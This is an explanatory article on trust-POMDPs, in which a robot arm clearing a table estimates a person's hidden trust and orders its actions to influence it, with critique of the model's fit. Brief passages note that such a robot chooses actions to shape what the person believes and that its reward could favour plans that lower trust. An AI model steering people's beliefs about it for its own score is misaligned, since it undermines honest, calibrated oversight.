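# Robots that plan with human trust as a hidden state (trust-POMDPs)

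## What is a robot that plans with a person's trust trying to do?

A trust-POMDP is a mathematical model that a robot can use to choose its actions when it works alongside a person. POMDP stands for "partially observable Markov decision process", a standard tool in robotics for planning when some facts are hidden. Here the hidden fact is the person's trust in the robot, which the robot has to estimate from what the person does. The robot picks actions partly for the work they get done and partly for their effect on that trust later. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the trust-POMDP at a robotics conference. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a longer version by the same five researchers, added a robot that sometimes fails.

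The researchers set out to solve a problem from one of their own studies, in which a person and a robot arm cleared a table together. The arm could handle every object on the table, but inexperienced participants often stopped it when it reached for the wine glass early on, because they were afraid the glass would fall and break. They had no way of knowing that the arm could handle the glass, and the arm could not speak, but it could change the order in which it picked things up.

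### Trust, disuse and misuse

"Trust" has a fairly settled meaning in research on automation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. When someone watches a robot lift a sealed plastic bottle, their trust in the robot hardly comes into play because they have almost nothing to lose, but it does when the robot lifts a wine glass, which could break.

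This definition treats trust as an attitude, distinct from the behaviour of relying on the machine. Lee and See place trust in the middle of a chain: beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but still work by hand because switching it on takes too long. The other most-cited definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, an analysis of the two definitions, connects them by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. This fits the example of the cleared table, where a person can reasonably let the robot take the bottle but stop it from taking the glass, with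 the same opinion of the robot in both cases. A robot that sees only behaviour therefore has to account for the risk before it draws conclusions about trust.

When trust and ability do not match, the result can be disuse or misuse, the usual terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Disuse means that people reject a machine that could have done the job. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Misuse means that people rely on a machine when they should not. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The participants who guarded the wine glass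 showed mild disuse. If the arm had been clumsy with glassware, their caution would have been correct, and the participants who sat back and watched would have been misusing it.

Chen and colleagues narrow the idea further, to ability alone. In their model, a person trusts the robot to the extent that they think it can do the task. Trust between people also rests on integrity and benevolence, but the model leaves these out. Chen and colleagues argue that automation has no intentions and that the person and robot share the same measure of success, so nobody should expect the robot to deceive them. This assumption is convenient for a first model, but it looks less secure once the robot starts choosing actions to change what the person thinks of it.

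### The table-clearing task

Chen and colleagues built a task around this problem, and it is small enough to work through by hand. A table holds three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step, the robot starts to move towards one of the remaining objects. The person sees which one and either intervenes by picking it up or lets the robot continue. This repeats until the table is empty. The person and robot score points as a team for each object as follows.

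| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stays put, robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Person stays put, robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A success earns a higher reward than an intervention because it saves the person effort. Dropping a sealed bottle carries no penalty because the person can pick it up again, but a dropped can spills its contents, and a broken glass is the worst outcome. Participants saw these rewards before they started. In the first version of the study the robot never failed, but Chen and colleagues did not tell participants this.

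How much a person needs to trust the robot before letting it act depends on the object. Suppose the person chooses whichever option earns more points on average. They would then stay put for the bottle if they think the robot has any chance of success, for the can if they think its chance is above two in three, and for the glass if they think it is above three in four. Someone who gives the robot a 70% chance with every object would let it handle the can but step in for the glass.

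If the robot never fails, the best possible score is 8, and each intervention loses that object's points. Suppose a person would stop the arm if it reached for the glass first, but would let it take the glass after watching it put away the other four objects. Starting with the glass then gives the team 5 points and leaving it until last gives 8, even though the robot is equally skilled in both cases. The three bottles are interchangeable, so there are only twenty possible orders, and the robot can influence the result only by choosing among them.

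The robot is trying to earn points, and the table gives none for trust or for a high rating from the person. Trust matters to the plan only because it changes how often the person will intervene, and interventions change the score. Chen and colleagues also describe the aim as bringing trust into line with the robot's abilities, but the mathematics includes only the points. Calibration improves when that earns more points, as it does when a capable robot works with a nervous partner. The same rule can favour a plan that lowers trust if the robot is likely to break the glass and the person is likely to let it try.

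### Why the plan needs a hidden state

The simpler tool for planning over several steps is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a state, which describes the situation (here, which objects are still on the table), actions, which move the situation from one state to another, and rewards, which score what happened. A solution, called a policy, gives an action for every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over the whole task, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything needed to predict what comes next, so the planner can ignore earlier states and actions.

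A person at the table breaks this requirement. Suppose only the can and the glass are left. The robot may have put away three bottles without trouble, or the person may have taken all three away from it. The table looks the same either way, but the person has seen the robot succeed only in the first case, so we shouldn't expect the same reaction when the robot reaches for the glass. The planner could include the whole history in the state, but the history gets longer at every step and the number of possible histories grows very fast, so finding the best policy soon becomes impractical.

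Chen and colleagues replace the full history with the person's current level of trust. They assume that past events affect the person's next decision only through this single number, which in their experiments takes one of seven values from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). Two histories that leave a person at level 4 count as the same. This makes the state small enough to compute with, but it loses information. A person who might have reached level 4 after one bad failure and several successes might not treat the glass the same way as someone who had been at level 4 the whole time.

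The robot can see the table but not the person's trust. A POMDP is an MDP in which the planner cannot see part of the state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible value of the hidden part. For the table-clearing robot, the belief is seven probabilities, one for each level of trust. The robot revises them each time the person intervenes or stays put. If it reaches for the glass and the person stays put, the low levels of trust become less likely, since people at those levels would usually have intervened. If it reaches for a bottle and the person stays put, it learns much less, because even a distrustful person has little reason to guard a bottle. The robot also adjusts the belief to account for how the person's trust changes with what they have just seen, since a success tends to raise it.

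A policy in a POMDP gives an action for each combination of visible state and belief, so two robots looking at identical tables may act differently because one has seen signs of trust and the other has not. An action can also be worth taking for its effect on trust. Picking up a bottle earns 1 point and picking up the glass earns 3, but the bottle may be the better first move if success with it makes the person less likely to intervene at the glass. An action may also be useful for what it reveals. By reaching for a risky object, the robot can find out how far the person trusts it. Chen and colleagues use a planner they call the myopic policy as their comparison. It assumes that the chance of an intervention on each object never changes, so it goes for the glass first because the glass is worth the most.

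### Where the idea came from

Most of the ingredients existed before 2018, and the oldest is a way of measuring trust. Around 1990 Bonnie Muir, at the University of Toronto, studied how far operators trusted automatic controllers in a simulated industrial process, and her questionnaire is still in use. Chen and colleagues gave their participants a version with four questions: how predictable the robot's behaviour is from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. Participants answer on a seven-point scale, and the trust score is the average of the four answers, so it ranges from 1 to 7. A later trust-POMDP, in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), uses the same questionnaire and scale.

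A planner needs a model of how trust changes, so a single trust score is of limited use. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, criticize most earlier studies for taking a "snapshot" of trust with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. An early exception was the time-series model that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. According to Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, it predicts trust in an automated system as a weighted sum of the system's performance and failure rate, both now and one step earlier. The model uses only the machine's record, and no evidence from what the operator does.

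Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek presented OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, in 2015. It estimates how much a person trusts a robot they are supervising, such as a drone following a coastline, when they can take over the controls at any moment. The model treats trust as a hidden number between 0 (complete distrust) and 1 (absolute trust), and updates its belief about that number every few seconds. The estimate rises or falls with the robot's performance. The model then rules out values that don't fit the supervisor's behaviour, which includes whether they took over, whether they pressed a button to report that their trust had risen or fallen, and occasionally a direct rating.

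Xu fitted a separate version of OPTIMo to each of 21 participants. For one of them, three seconds of good performance raised trust by 0.0064 and the onset of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, so this supervisor's trust was quicker to fall than to rise. Across the participants, how often people took over was more closely related to the trust they reported than the robot's own record of its failures was. That is encouraging for a robot which, like the one at the table, has little else to go on. (Xu also instructed participants to set aside any doubts about the robot's intentions and to judge only its performance, much the same restriction that Chen and colleagues later adopted.)

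The other precursor is work on robots that plan around a different hidden quantity, a person's adaptability, which is the probability that they will switch to the robot's way of doing things. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), which extends a 2016 paper, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. The robot does better facing the door, where its sensor has a clear view, but a person who doesn't know this may prefer to turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move. The robot keeps to its own strategy for a few steps to learn how adaptable the person is. It then guides an adaptable person towards the better strategy and gives way to a stubborn one, because insisting could lose the person's trust.

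In an online experiment with 69 people, participants were more likely to adapt to this robot than to one that had learned their preferences, and they found it more trustworthy than one that always insisted on the best strategy. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues applied the method to an assistive arm that people steer with a joystick, and tested it on 51 people. The person's input does not move anything by itself in this setup, so a robot that maximised only task performance would have ignored its user entirely. To prevent this, the researchers had to add a penalty for disagreement to the rewards.

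These robots already planned with a belief about how adaptable a person was, and already acted to learn more about it. But they treated adaptability as a fixed trait that they could discover but not change. Trust was a reason for the robot to give way, and researchers asked participants about it afterwards. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa predicted that stubborn participants would come to trust the robot more over repeated trials and would then become more willing to adapt. An experiment with 43 people did not support the prediction.

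In 2018, Chen and colleagues made trust the hidden state and used the model of trust to choose the robot's actions. They describe this as closing the loop between trust modelling and robot decision-making. The claim is fair, although Xu's thesis had already used OPTIMo in robots that switched to a more conservative style of control when they detected a loss of trust. Those robots reacted after trust had fallen, whereas a robot using the trust-POMDP compares, before it touches anything, how each sequence of actions would change the person's trust and what the person would then allow. It needs a trust dynamics model, which gives the change in trust after a success, a failure or an intervention, and a human decision model, which gives the chance of an intervention at each level of trust. Chen and colleagues estimated both from people they recruited online, who watched videos of the arm at work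 and filled in Muir's questionnaire again after every object.

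## How does the robot infer trust and plan with it?

Chen and colleagues start with an ordinary MDP for the team and build the trust dynamics model and the human decision model into it. If the robot knew how the person would respond to every reach, it could work out the best order of objects straight away. It doesn't know, so it uses trust to predict the responses.

### Replacing the history with one number

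In principle, the person's response could depend on everything that has happened since the start. If the robot never drops anything, there are 20 possible orders of objects and 32 patterns of response, since the person can intervene or stay put at each of the five objects. That makes 640 complete histories. A computer can handle 640, but with ten different objects the number is about 3.7 billion. Learning how people respond is a problem even with five objects, because researchers would have to watch enough people go through each history to estimate what they do next.

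With θ for the person's current level of trust, the assumption that lets Chen and colleagues drop the history is:

P(person's action | table, robot's action, whole history) ≈ P(person's action | table, robot's action, θ)

The rest of the model depends on this relation, which Chen and colleagues wrote with an equals sign in a preprint but called an approximation in the published article.

The state of the POMDP then has two parts, which are the visible table and the hidden θ. The table changes in an obvious way, because one object leaves it at each step. Trust changes according to the trust dynamics model:

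p(next θ | current θ, performance)

"Performance" means the kind of object involved in the latest event and whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened. There are three kinds of object and three outcomes, so the robot has nine seven-by-seven tables, each giving the chance of moving from any level of trust to any other. These chances depend only on the current level and the latest event. The later trust-POMDP in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* has the same structure, but the change in trust also depends on what kind of incident the robot ran into.

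The robot's aim is to make the following total as large as possible on average:

r₀ + 0.99 r₁ + 0.99² r₂ + …

Each r is the team's points at one step. The factor of 0.99 makes later points count for slightly less, so a success with the glass is worth 3 points at the first step and 2.88 at the fifth. Trust itself earns no points, so any trust left once the table is empty adds nothing to the total, even if the same person will work with the robot again tomorrow.

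### How trust becomes a decision

The human decision model has two stages. In the first, the person's trust determines how likely they think the robot is to succeed with the object it is reaching for. Call this estimate b:

b = S(γθ + η)

S is the sigmoid function, S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when z is 0, about 0.95 when z is 3 and about 0.05 when z is −3. Each kind of object has its own γ and η. A higher η means that people give the robot a better chance of success with that object at every level of trust, and γ sets how much that chance changes with each extra level. For example, if γ were 0.7 and η were −2 for the glass (invented numbers), a person at trust level 4 would give the robot a 69% chance of success, and a person at level 6 would give it 90%.

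In the second stage, the person weighs this estimate against the points at stake:

P(stay put) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

The part in brackets is the average number of points the person expects if they stay put. Intervening always earns 0, so the person is more likely to stay put when this average is positive and more likely to intervene when it is negative. For the glass, the average is 3b − 9(1 − b), or 12b − 9, which equals zero when b is 0.75. For the can, it is 6b − 4, which equals zero when b is two thirds. For a bottle, it is b, so there is no break-even point.

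These match the thresholds for someone who always picks the higher-scoring option, but the sigmoid makes the switch between options gradual. A person whose estimate is exactly 0.75 lets the robot take the glass half the time. At 0.9, they let it do so 86% of the time and otherwise make the choice that is worse by their own estimate. A rule like this, which makes better options more likely but never certain, is called a softmax rule.

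The formula gives odd results when little is at stake. Since b lies between 0 and 1, the chance of staying put for a bottle can only range from 50% to 73%. Someone who was certain the robot would succeed would still intervene 27% of the time at a bottle, but only 5% of the time at the glass. This happens because the formula uses the reward points without scaling them. Softmax rules often include a parameter for how strongly people respond to differences in value, but Chen and colleagues leave it out. Multiplying every reward by ten would therefore make the formula predict much more decisive people, even though the choice they faced was the same.

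### Reading trust from a decision

The robot infers trust from what the person does, using Bayes' rule. It multiplies its probability for each level of trust by the chance that someone at that level would have acted as this person did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The human decision model supplies the chance of the action at each level.

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose there are only two levels of trust. A person with low trust gives the robot a 0.7 chance of success with any object, and a person with high trust gives it 0.9. The robot starts out thinking that the two levels are equally likely, and then it reaches for the glass. The formula gives a 35% chance that a low-trust person stays put and an 86% chance that a high-trust person does. If the person does stay put, the probability of high trust rises to 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.35), or about 0.71.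 If they intervene, it falls to about 0.18. The same calculation for all three kinds of object gives these results:

| Robot reaches for | Chance of staying put, low trust | Chance of staying put, high trust | Probability of high trust if the person stays put | Probability of high trust if the person intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Fish can | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
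| Wine glass | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The robot learns almost nothing about trust when the person lets it take a bottle. If trust stayed constant, the person would have to let it take about fourteen bottles in a row to give as much evidence of high trust as letting it take the glass once. This is because more is at stake with the glass. Raising the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9 changes the expected score by 2.4 points for the glass but only 0.2 for a bottle, so trust has a much larger effect on whether the person lets the robot take the glass.

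Risky objects are most informative when the person's estimate might be on either side of the break-even point. Someone who gave the robot a 10% chance of succeeding with the glass and someone who gave it 30% would both intervene nearly every time, so an intervention would not help the robot tell them apart.

After updating on the person's decision, the robot updates again on the outcome, which can change the person's trust. Suppose a success moves a low-trust person to high trust 30% of the time, and an intervention leaves trust unchanged. If the person lets the robot take a bottle and it succeeds, the decision raises the probability of high trust from 0.50 to 0.52, and seeing the success raises it to 0.66. The robot has learned very little about how much the person trusted it before, but it has good reason to think they trust it more now.

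With seven levels, the full update is:

new probability of level θ′ ∝ Σ p(θ′ | θ, performance) × P(decision | table, object, θ) × old probability of θ

The sum runs over all seven values of the old level θ, and the sign ∝ means that the robot rescales the seven results to add up to 1. In the experiments, the robot relied on its own belief and never used the participants' questionnaire answers.

### Choosing the next object

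The same made-up numbers show how the robot plans. Suppose one bottle and the glass are left, and the robot never fails. The table gives the average discounted points that each of the two possible plans would earn.

| Plan | If trust is low | If trust is high | If both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, then bottle | 1.73 | 3.28 | 2.50 |
| Bottle, then glass | 2.02 | 3.26 | 2.64 |

The chance that a low-trust person will stay put while the robot takes the glass rises from 35% to 46% if the robot takes the bottle first. This is a useful gain because the glass is worth 3 points. A high-trust person's trust doesn't need to be raised, and the robot does very slightly better by taking the glass first because early points count for a little more. If low and high trust are equally likely, the robot should take the bottle first. It should start with the glass only if it is more than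 94% sure that trust is high.

If successes had no effect on trust, the two plans' rewards would differ only because of the discount factor of 0.99, so the robot should take the object with the highest expected reward first. The myopic policy is computed as if this were the case.

In this example, what the robot learns from its first move has no value, since only one object is left to take afterwards. It becomes useful if the can is still on the table too. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that trust is high and reaches for the can. If the person doesn't intervene and the robot succeeds, that probability rises to 95%, which is above the threshold, so the robot should take the glass next. If the person intervenes, the probability drops to 80%, and the robot should take the bottle next. Reaching for the can may earn 2 points and raise the person's trust, and it also helps the robot choose between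 the remaining objects.

Chen and colleagues describe these effects as exploitation, which means earning points now, and exploration, which covers both finding out about trust and changing it. The robot compares the total points it expects from each course of action, so nobody has to decide how much weight each effect deserves. Information or a change in trust is worth whatever it adds to that total. Near the 94% threshold, the two plans are worth almost the same, so knowing which side of it the person is on adds very little. The information is worth much more if the robot is likely to break the glass, because a person who trusts it too much could then lose the team 9 points. In simulations of that case, the robot reaches for the can first to find out how much the person trusts it.

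### Computing the policy

Each of the five objects is either on the table or gone, so the table has 32 possible arrangements. Combined with seven levels of trust, that makes 224 states. The robot can see the table and is unsure only about trust, so its belief needs seven probabilities, one for each trust level, instead of the 224 a general POMDP would need.

*Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, by Ong, Png and colleagues, shows that planning is much faster when the program takes advantage of this. Its example is an underwater vehicle that knows its depth and heading but not its horizontal position. A belief over all of these would have 12,500 entries. If the vehicle treats depth and heading as known, it needs only 100 entries at a time, one for each possible position. For the table-clearing robot, the belief shrinks from 224 entries to seven.

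The seven probabilities can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs and the robot cannot store an action for each. In the table of two plans, each plan has one value for low trust and one for high trust, and its value at any belief in between is a weighted average of the two. The two rows are therefore enough to choose the better plan at every belief. Researchers call such a row an α-vector (alpha-vector). In the full problem, each α-vector has seven entries, one per level of trust, and a label for the first action of its plan. A policy has a set of these vectors for each of the 32 tables. To choose an action, the robot takes the set for the current table, averages each vector's entries using its belief as the weights, and picks the action of the vector with the highest average.

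The remaining problem is to find a good set of vectors. Chen and colleagues use a program called SARSOP, short for "Successive Approximations of the Reachable Space under Optimal Policies". Exact solutions are out of reach for most problems. According to Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008), in *SARSOP*, the best exact methods had until shortly before then needed hours for problems with only a dozen states. SARSOP is a point-based method, meaning that it samples a limited number of beliefs and computes a good approximate policy from them. It repeats three steps:

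1. **Sample.** Starting from the robot's initial belief, the program builds a tree of beliefs that the robot could come to hold. Each branch is an action followed by an observation, such as "reach for a bottle, person stays put".
2. **Back up.** At selected beliefs in the tree, the program looks one step ahead, finds the best action and adds an α-vector for it. The values at later beliefs pass back towards the start in this way.
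3. **Prune.** The program throws away beliefs and vectors that a good policy would not use.

SARSOP is efficient because it aims to sample only the beliefs that the best policy would reach. A robot that acts sensibly will never hold most of the possible beliefs, since it could reach them only by making bad choices. The best policy isn't known in advance, so SARSOP keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of how much reward the robot can collect, and uses them to choose which beliefs to sample. It stops when the gap between the estimates at the initial belief is small enough or time runs out, and it can return the best policy found so far at any point.

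The table-clearing task is small for a method like this. Kurniawati, Du and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Motion Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Long Time Horizons* that the fastest solvers at the time could handle at most about 100,000 states. They found long tasks harder than large ones, because the tree of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Chen and colleagues put the number of states at four to the power of the number of objects, which is higher than the 224 above, and estimate that SARSOP could handle about nine objects.

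For larger problems, they suggest solvers that plan only from the robot's current belief and replan after each step. One of these, DESPOT, has driven a vehicle through a crowd, making three decisions a second and planning 90 steps ahead.

### Does one number capture the history?

SARSOP finds a nearly optimal policy for working with the modeled person. How well the policy works with a real person depends on whether a single level of trust summarizes what that person has seen well enough, and Chen and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that it does.

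In their experiments, a success raised trust more in the first two steps than later. The effect was clearest for the can and the glass with the real robot. Earlier work by Munjal Desai and colleagues, which they cite, had similarly found that early failures damaged trust far more than late ones. So two people at trust level 4 may react differently to the same success if one has just started and the other is nearly finished. The original trust dynamics model does not allow for this difference.

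Chen and colleagues responded by fitting one set of trust dynamics for the first two steps and another for the last three. Under the new policy, the robot takes the can second instead of fourth, because an early success with it raises trust more. This change is easy to make because the robot can tell which step it is on by counting the objects left. It would be harder to account for other parts of the history, such as whether a failure came before or after a run of successes. The data for the new dynamics also came from only 20 people.

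To test whether trust helps to predict what people do, Chen and colleagues compared their human decision model with a version in which the person's estimate of the robot's chances of success with each object never changes. The trust-based model fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40, so the observed choices were about 20 times as probable under it. However, it has at least three more parameters, and extra parameters improve the fit of almost any model. Akaike's correction, which is commonly used, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter, and that would remove nearly the whole advantage. The difference in fit is therefore weak evidence that trust belongs in the model, although people did intervene less as their trust rose, especially at the glass among those who reported the highest trust.

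Trust may also vary from task to task. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) tested this with 32 people in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. In the household part of the study, participants watched a robot perform two tasks, either picking up objects or finding its way around a room. The robot succeeded at both or failed at both. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted it to do other tasks. On average, these ratings differed from their rating for the task they had watched by 0.28 for tasks of the same kind and by 1.78 for tasks of the other kind. A second part of the study, with a simulated self-driving car, also found a significant difference.

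Soh and colleagues conclude that a single overall level of trust is suitable when the tasks are fixed or vary little. Table clearing fits fairly well, since every action is picking something up, and they put a soda bottle and a glass cup in the same category. But after participants had watched the robot succeed at household tasks, their trust carried over better to tasks they considered easier than to ones they considered harder. A robot that starts with bottles so that people will let it pick up the glass needs trust to carry over from an easier task to a harder one, where it carries over less well.

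The trust-POMDP partly allows for this because γ and η differ between objects, so a rise in trust can change the person's estimate a little for the glass and a lot for the can. But it cannot represent someone who becomes more confident only about bottles, unless trust has no effect on that person's estimates for the other objects.

### Other reasons to intervene

The robot treats an intervention as evidence of low trust, though *Trust-Aware Motion Planning* gives low trust only as an example of why a person might intervene. The softmax rule allows for other causes by making every choice partly random, which works well enough if those causes are random. For instance, some online participants in Chen and colleagues' study did not pay full attention, which would mostly add noise. A cause that affects the same person at every step is more of a problem, because the robot will keep interpreting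 it as distrust.

People might disagree with what the robot is trying to do. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, studied this with 400 online participants, who sent a simulated drone on search missions. On each mission, they either let the drone choose between two locations or gave up points to steer it themselves. Some drones were more capable than others, and some took more risks. Participants then made the same kind of decision for mapping and firefighting, without seeing the results.

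Whether participants would hand over control depended on their estimates of the drone's ability and intentions, as well as on how much they said they trusted it overall. For example, a participant could think a drone perfectly capable and still take over because it preferred riskier locations than they did.

Xie and colleagues also told half of their participants that another person was steering the drone, although the same software was in control for everyone. These participants reported significantly more trust, but they did not always hand over control more often. Reported trust can therefore differ without a matching difference in behaviour, which complicates inference for a model that learns about trust from questionnaires and then infers it from behaviour.

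Differences of intention should matter less in the table-clearing task, because the person and the robot share one score. According to *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023), a single question about trust may be enough when it is clear what the robot will do, but more open situations need a questionnaire that separates trust in the robot's capacity from moral trust, such as trust in its sincerity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that several dimensions might represent trust more accurately, and later models, such as the one in *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), have the robot estimate more than one hidden quantity.

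Self-confidence may also affect whether a person intervenes. Xie and colleagues recount Lee and Moray's finding that operators were more likely to rely on a machine when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. The trust-POMDP doesn't account for this, because in the model an intervention always earns 0 points and the person never drops anything. Someone nervous about handling a wine glass may leave it to a robot they don't much trust, and the robot will then overestimate their trust.

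Some people are more trusting than others before they have seen a robot do anything. The seven levels can represent that, since the robot can start out unsure of the person's level. But Chen and colleagues apply the same γ and η to everyone, which they list as a limitation of their work. If a person trusts the robot completely but always picks up glasses themselves out of habit, the robot's estimate of their trust falls each time they take one. The robot may then use its next moves to build trust that the person already has.

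## How is the model of trust learned from people?

Before the robot can plan, the trust-POMDP needs parameter values for the trust dynamics model and for the human decision model (γ and η). Chen and colleagues estimated them from data on people who did the table-clearing task online.

### Collecting the data

The participants were 231 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short tasks. Nine were excluded because they failed an attention check or left their data incomplete, which left 222. Each participant first saw the rewards and filled in Muir's four-question trust questionnaire. Then, for each of the five objects, they watched a video of the arm reaching for it, chose whether to intervene or stay put, watched a video of the result and filled in the questionnaire again. This gave five decisions and six trust scores per participant.

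The data came from two sessions. In the first, which Chen and colleagues described in their preprint, the robot always succeeded, and they kept 76 participants. For the longer article, they added a second session with the other 146 participants, in which the robot often failed. This session provided the only data on how a failure changes trust, which the planner needed to weigh the effect of failing on purpose.

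The researchers also had to decide in what order the robot should take the objects. There are twenty possible orders, so if the robot had always chosen at random, only about eleven people would have seen each one. The researchers were most interested in a few of them, such as taking the glass first or last. In half of the trials, the robot therefore chose from a list of pre-set orders, to give more data on those cases. In the other half it used a random order, because the planner compares every possible order and also needs data on how people react in situations outside the list.

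In both halves, the robot kept to its order whatever the person did, which makes the data easier to interpret. If the robot had held back the glass whenever someone seemed nervous, the people who saw the glass last would have been more nervous than average, and the effect of the order would have been hard to separate from the effect of their nervousness.

### Fitting the trust dynamics

With 222 participants and five objects, Chen and colleagues had 1,110 before-and-after pairs of trust scores. That is too few to fill in the nine seven-by-seven tables directly. The tables contain 378 separate probabilities, and many of them would have rested on one or two people or on nobody at all. Instead, they assumed that trust follows a simple formula:

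next θ ~ N(αθ + β, σ²)

The next level of trust follows a bell curve with average αθ + β and spread σ. Each combination of object and outcome has its own α, β and σ, which makes 27 numbers. One more number allows for error in the questionnaire, since a person's answers may be a little above or below their actual trust. This is called a linear Gaussian system, and Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo uses a similar one.

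Here is an illustration with invented coefficients for one object:

| | α | β | Average next trust from level 2 | From level 4 | From level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Robot fails | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Person intervenes | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |

When α is below 1, the change in trust depends on the person's starting level. In this example, a success adds 1 point for someone at level 2 but only 0.2 for someone at level 6.

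The planner needs trust to be a whole number from 1 to 7, so Chen and colleagues calculate the height of the bell curve at each level and rescale the heights to add up to 1. If σ is 0.8 in the top row, someone at level 4 who sees a success has a 44% chance of moving to level 5, a 38% chance of staying at 4, an 11% chance of reaching 6 and a 7% chance of dropping to 3.

The researchers estimated the coefficients with Bayesian inference, which the robot also uses to infer trust from a decision. For any set of coefficients, the formula gives the probability of the questionnaire scores that participants reported. A set is more plausible if it makes those scores more probable. There are far too many possible sets to check them all, so the researchers used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which they ran in a program called Stan. The program moves from one set to another, recording each one, and spends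 more time among sets that fit the data well.

The result is a large sample of plausible sets of coefficients. The more a coefficient varies across these sets, the less precisely the data determine its value. However, the planner does not account for this uncertainty and treats every table as correct.

### What the fit showed

Trust rose after a success and fell after a failure. After an intervention it stayed the same or fell slightly, which is reasonable because a person who takes the object away learns nothing new about whether the robot could have handled it. People with high trust lost more after a failure, and people with low trust gained more after a success. This is partly because the scale ran from 1 to 7, so people at either end could only move toward the middle.

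The estimates for failures are weakest at low levels of trust. Participants see the robot drop the glass only if they let it try, and people with little trust tend to intervene. The robot reached for the glass 222 times, but it never failed in the 76 attempts of the first session, and people could still stop it in the second. The model's prediction for a distrustful person who has just watched the glass break therefore comes largely from extending a straight line fitted to data from more trusting people.

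Pooling the two sessions also relies on the assumption that a participant's current trust level captures everything in their past that affects how their trust will change. A participant at level 3 in the first session had never seen the robot fail, so they were probably sceptical from the start. Someone at level 3 in the second session may have started at 6 and then watched the robot drop two objects. Under this assumption, both would react the same way to the robot's next success.

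### Does trust help to predict what people do?

The trust-based decision model fitted people's choices only slightly better than the trust-free version, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40. A log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigned to people's actual choices, so a score closer to zero is better.

The two scores appear to come from the first session alone. Chen and colleagues had already published the same figures, to two decimal places, in the preprint, when they had no data on failures. The scores also can't cover all 222 participants if they are ordinary log-likelihoods summed over every choice. The decision formula never gives more than a 73% chance that a person stays put at a bottle, so the 666 bottle choices alone would bring the score down to −208 or lower.

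If the scores cover the 380 choices of the first session, the trust-based model gave a typical choice a probability of 66.8%, only slightly more than the trust-free model's 66.3%. The trust-free model is the trust-based one with every γ set to zero, so a standard likelihood-ratio test with three extra parameters applies. If trust had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 11% of the time. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily than Akaike's correction, would favour the trust-free model. These calculations are rough, partly because they treat each participant's five choices as independent.

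A better test would fit both models to some participants and compare how well they predict the other participants' choices. Extra parameters that had only fitted noise would make those predictions worse. Chen and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold for new people.

It is also unclear why the trust-based model fits better. The planner assumes that people become less likely to intervene when the robot raises their trust. But the model would also fit better if some people were more trusting than others throughout the task and intervened less, even if nothing the robot did made any difference. Experiments with the finished policy are better evidence of whether the robot's actions matter, because one group works with a robot that takes the glass first and another with a robot that builds trust before reaching for it.

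### Early outcomes count for more

Chen and colleagues fit separate dynamics for the first two steps because early successes had a larger effect on trust than later ones. Psychologists call this a primacy effect, in which people give a performer more credit for doing well early than for doing equally well later.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 20 people who worked with the real robot provided only 100 changes in trust, and a model with separate coefficients for every object, outcome and period has 37 parameters to estimate from them.

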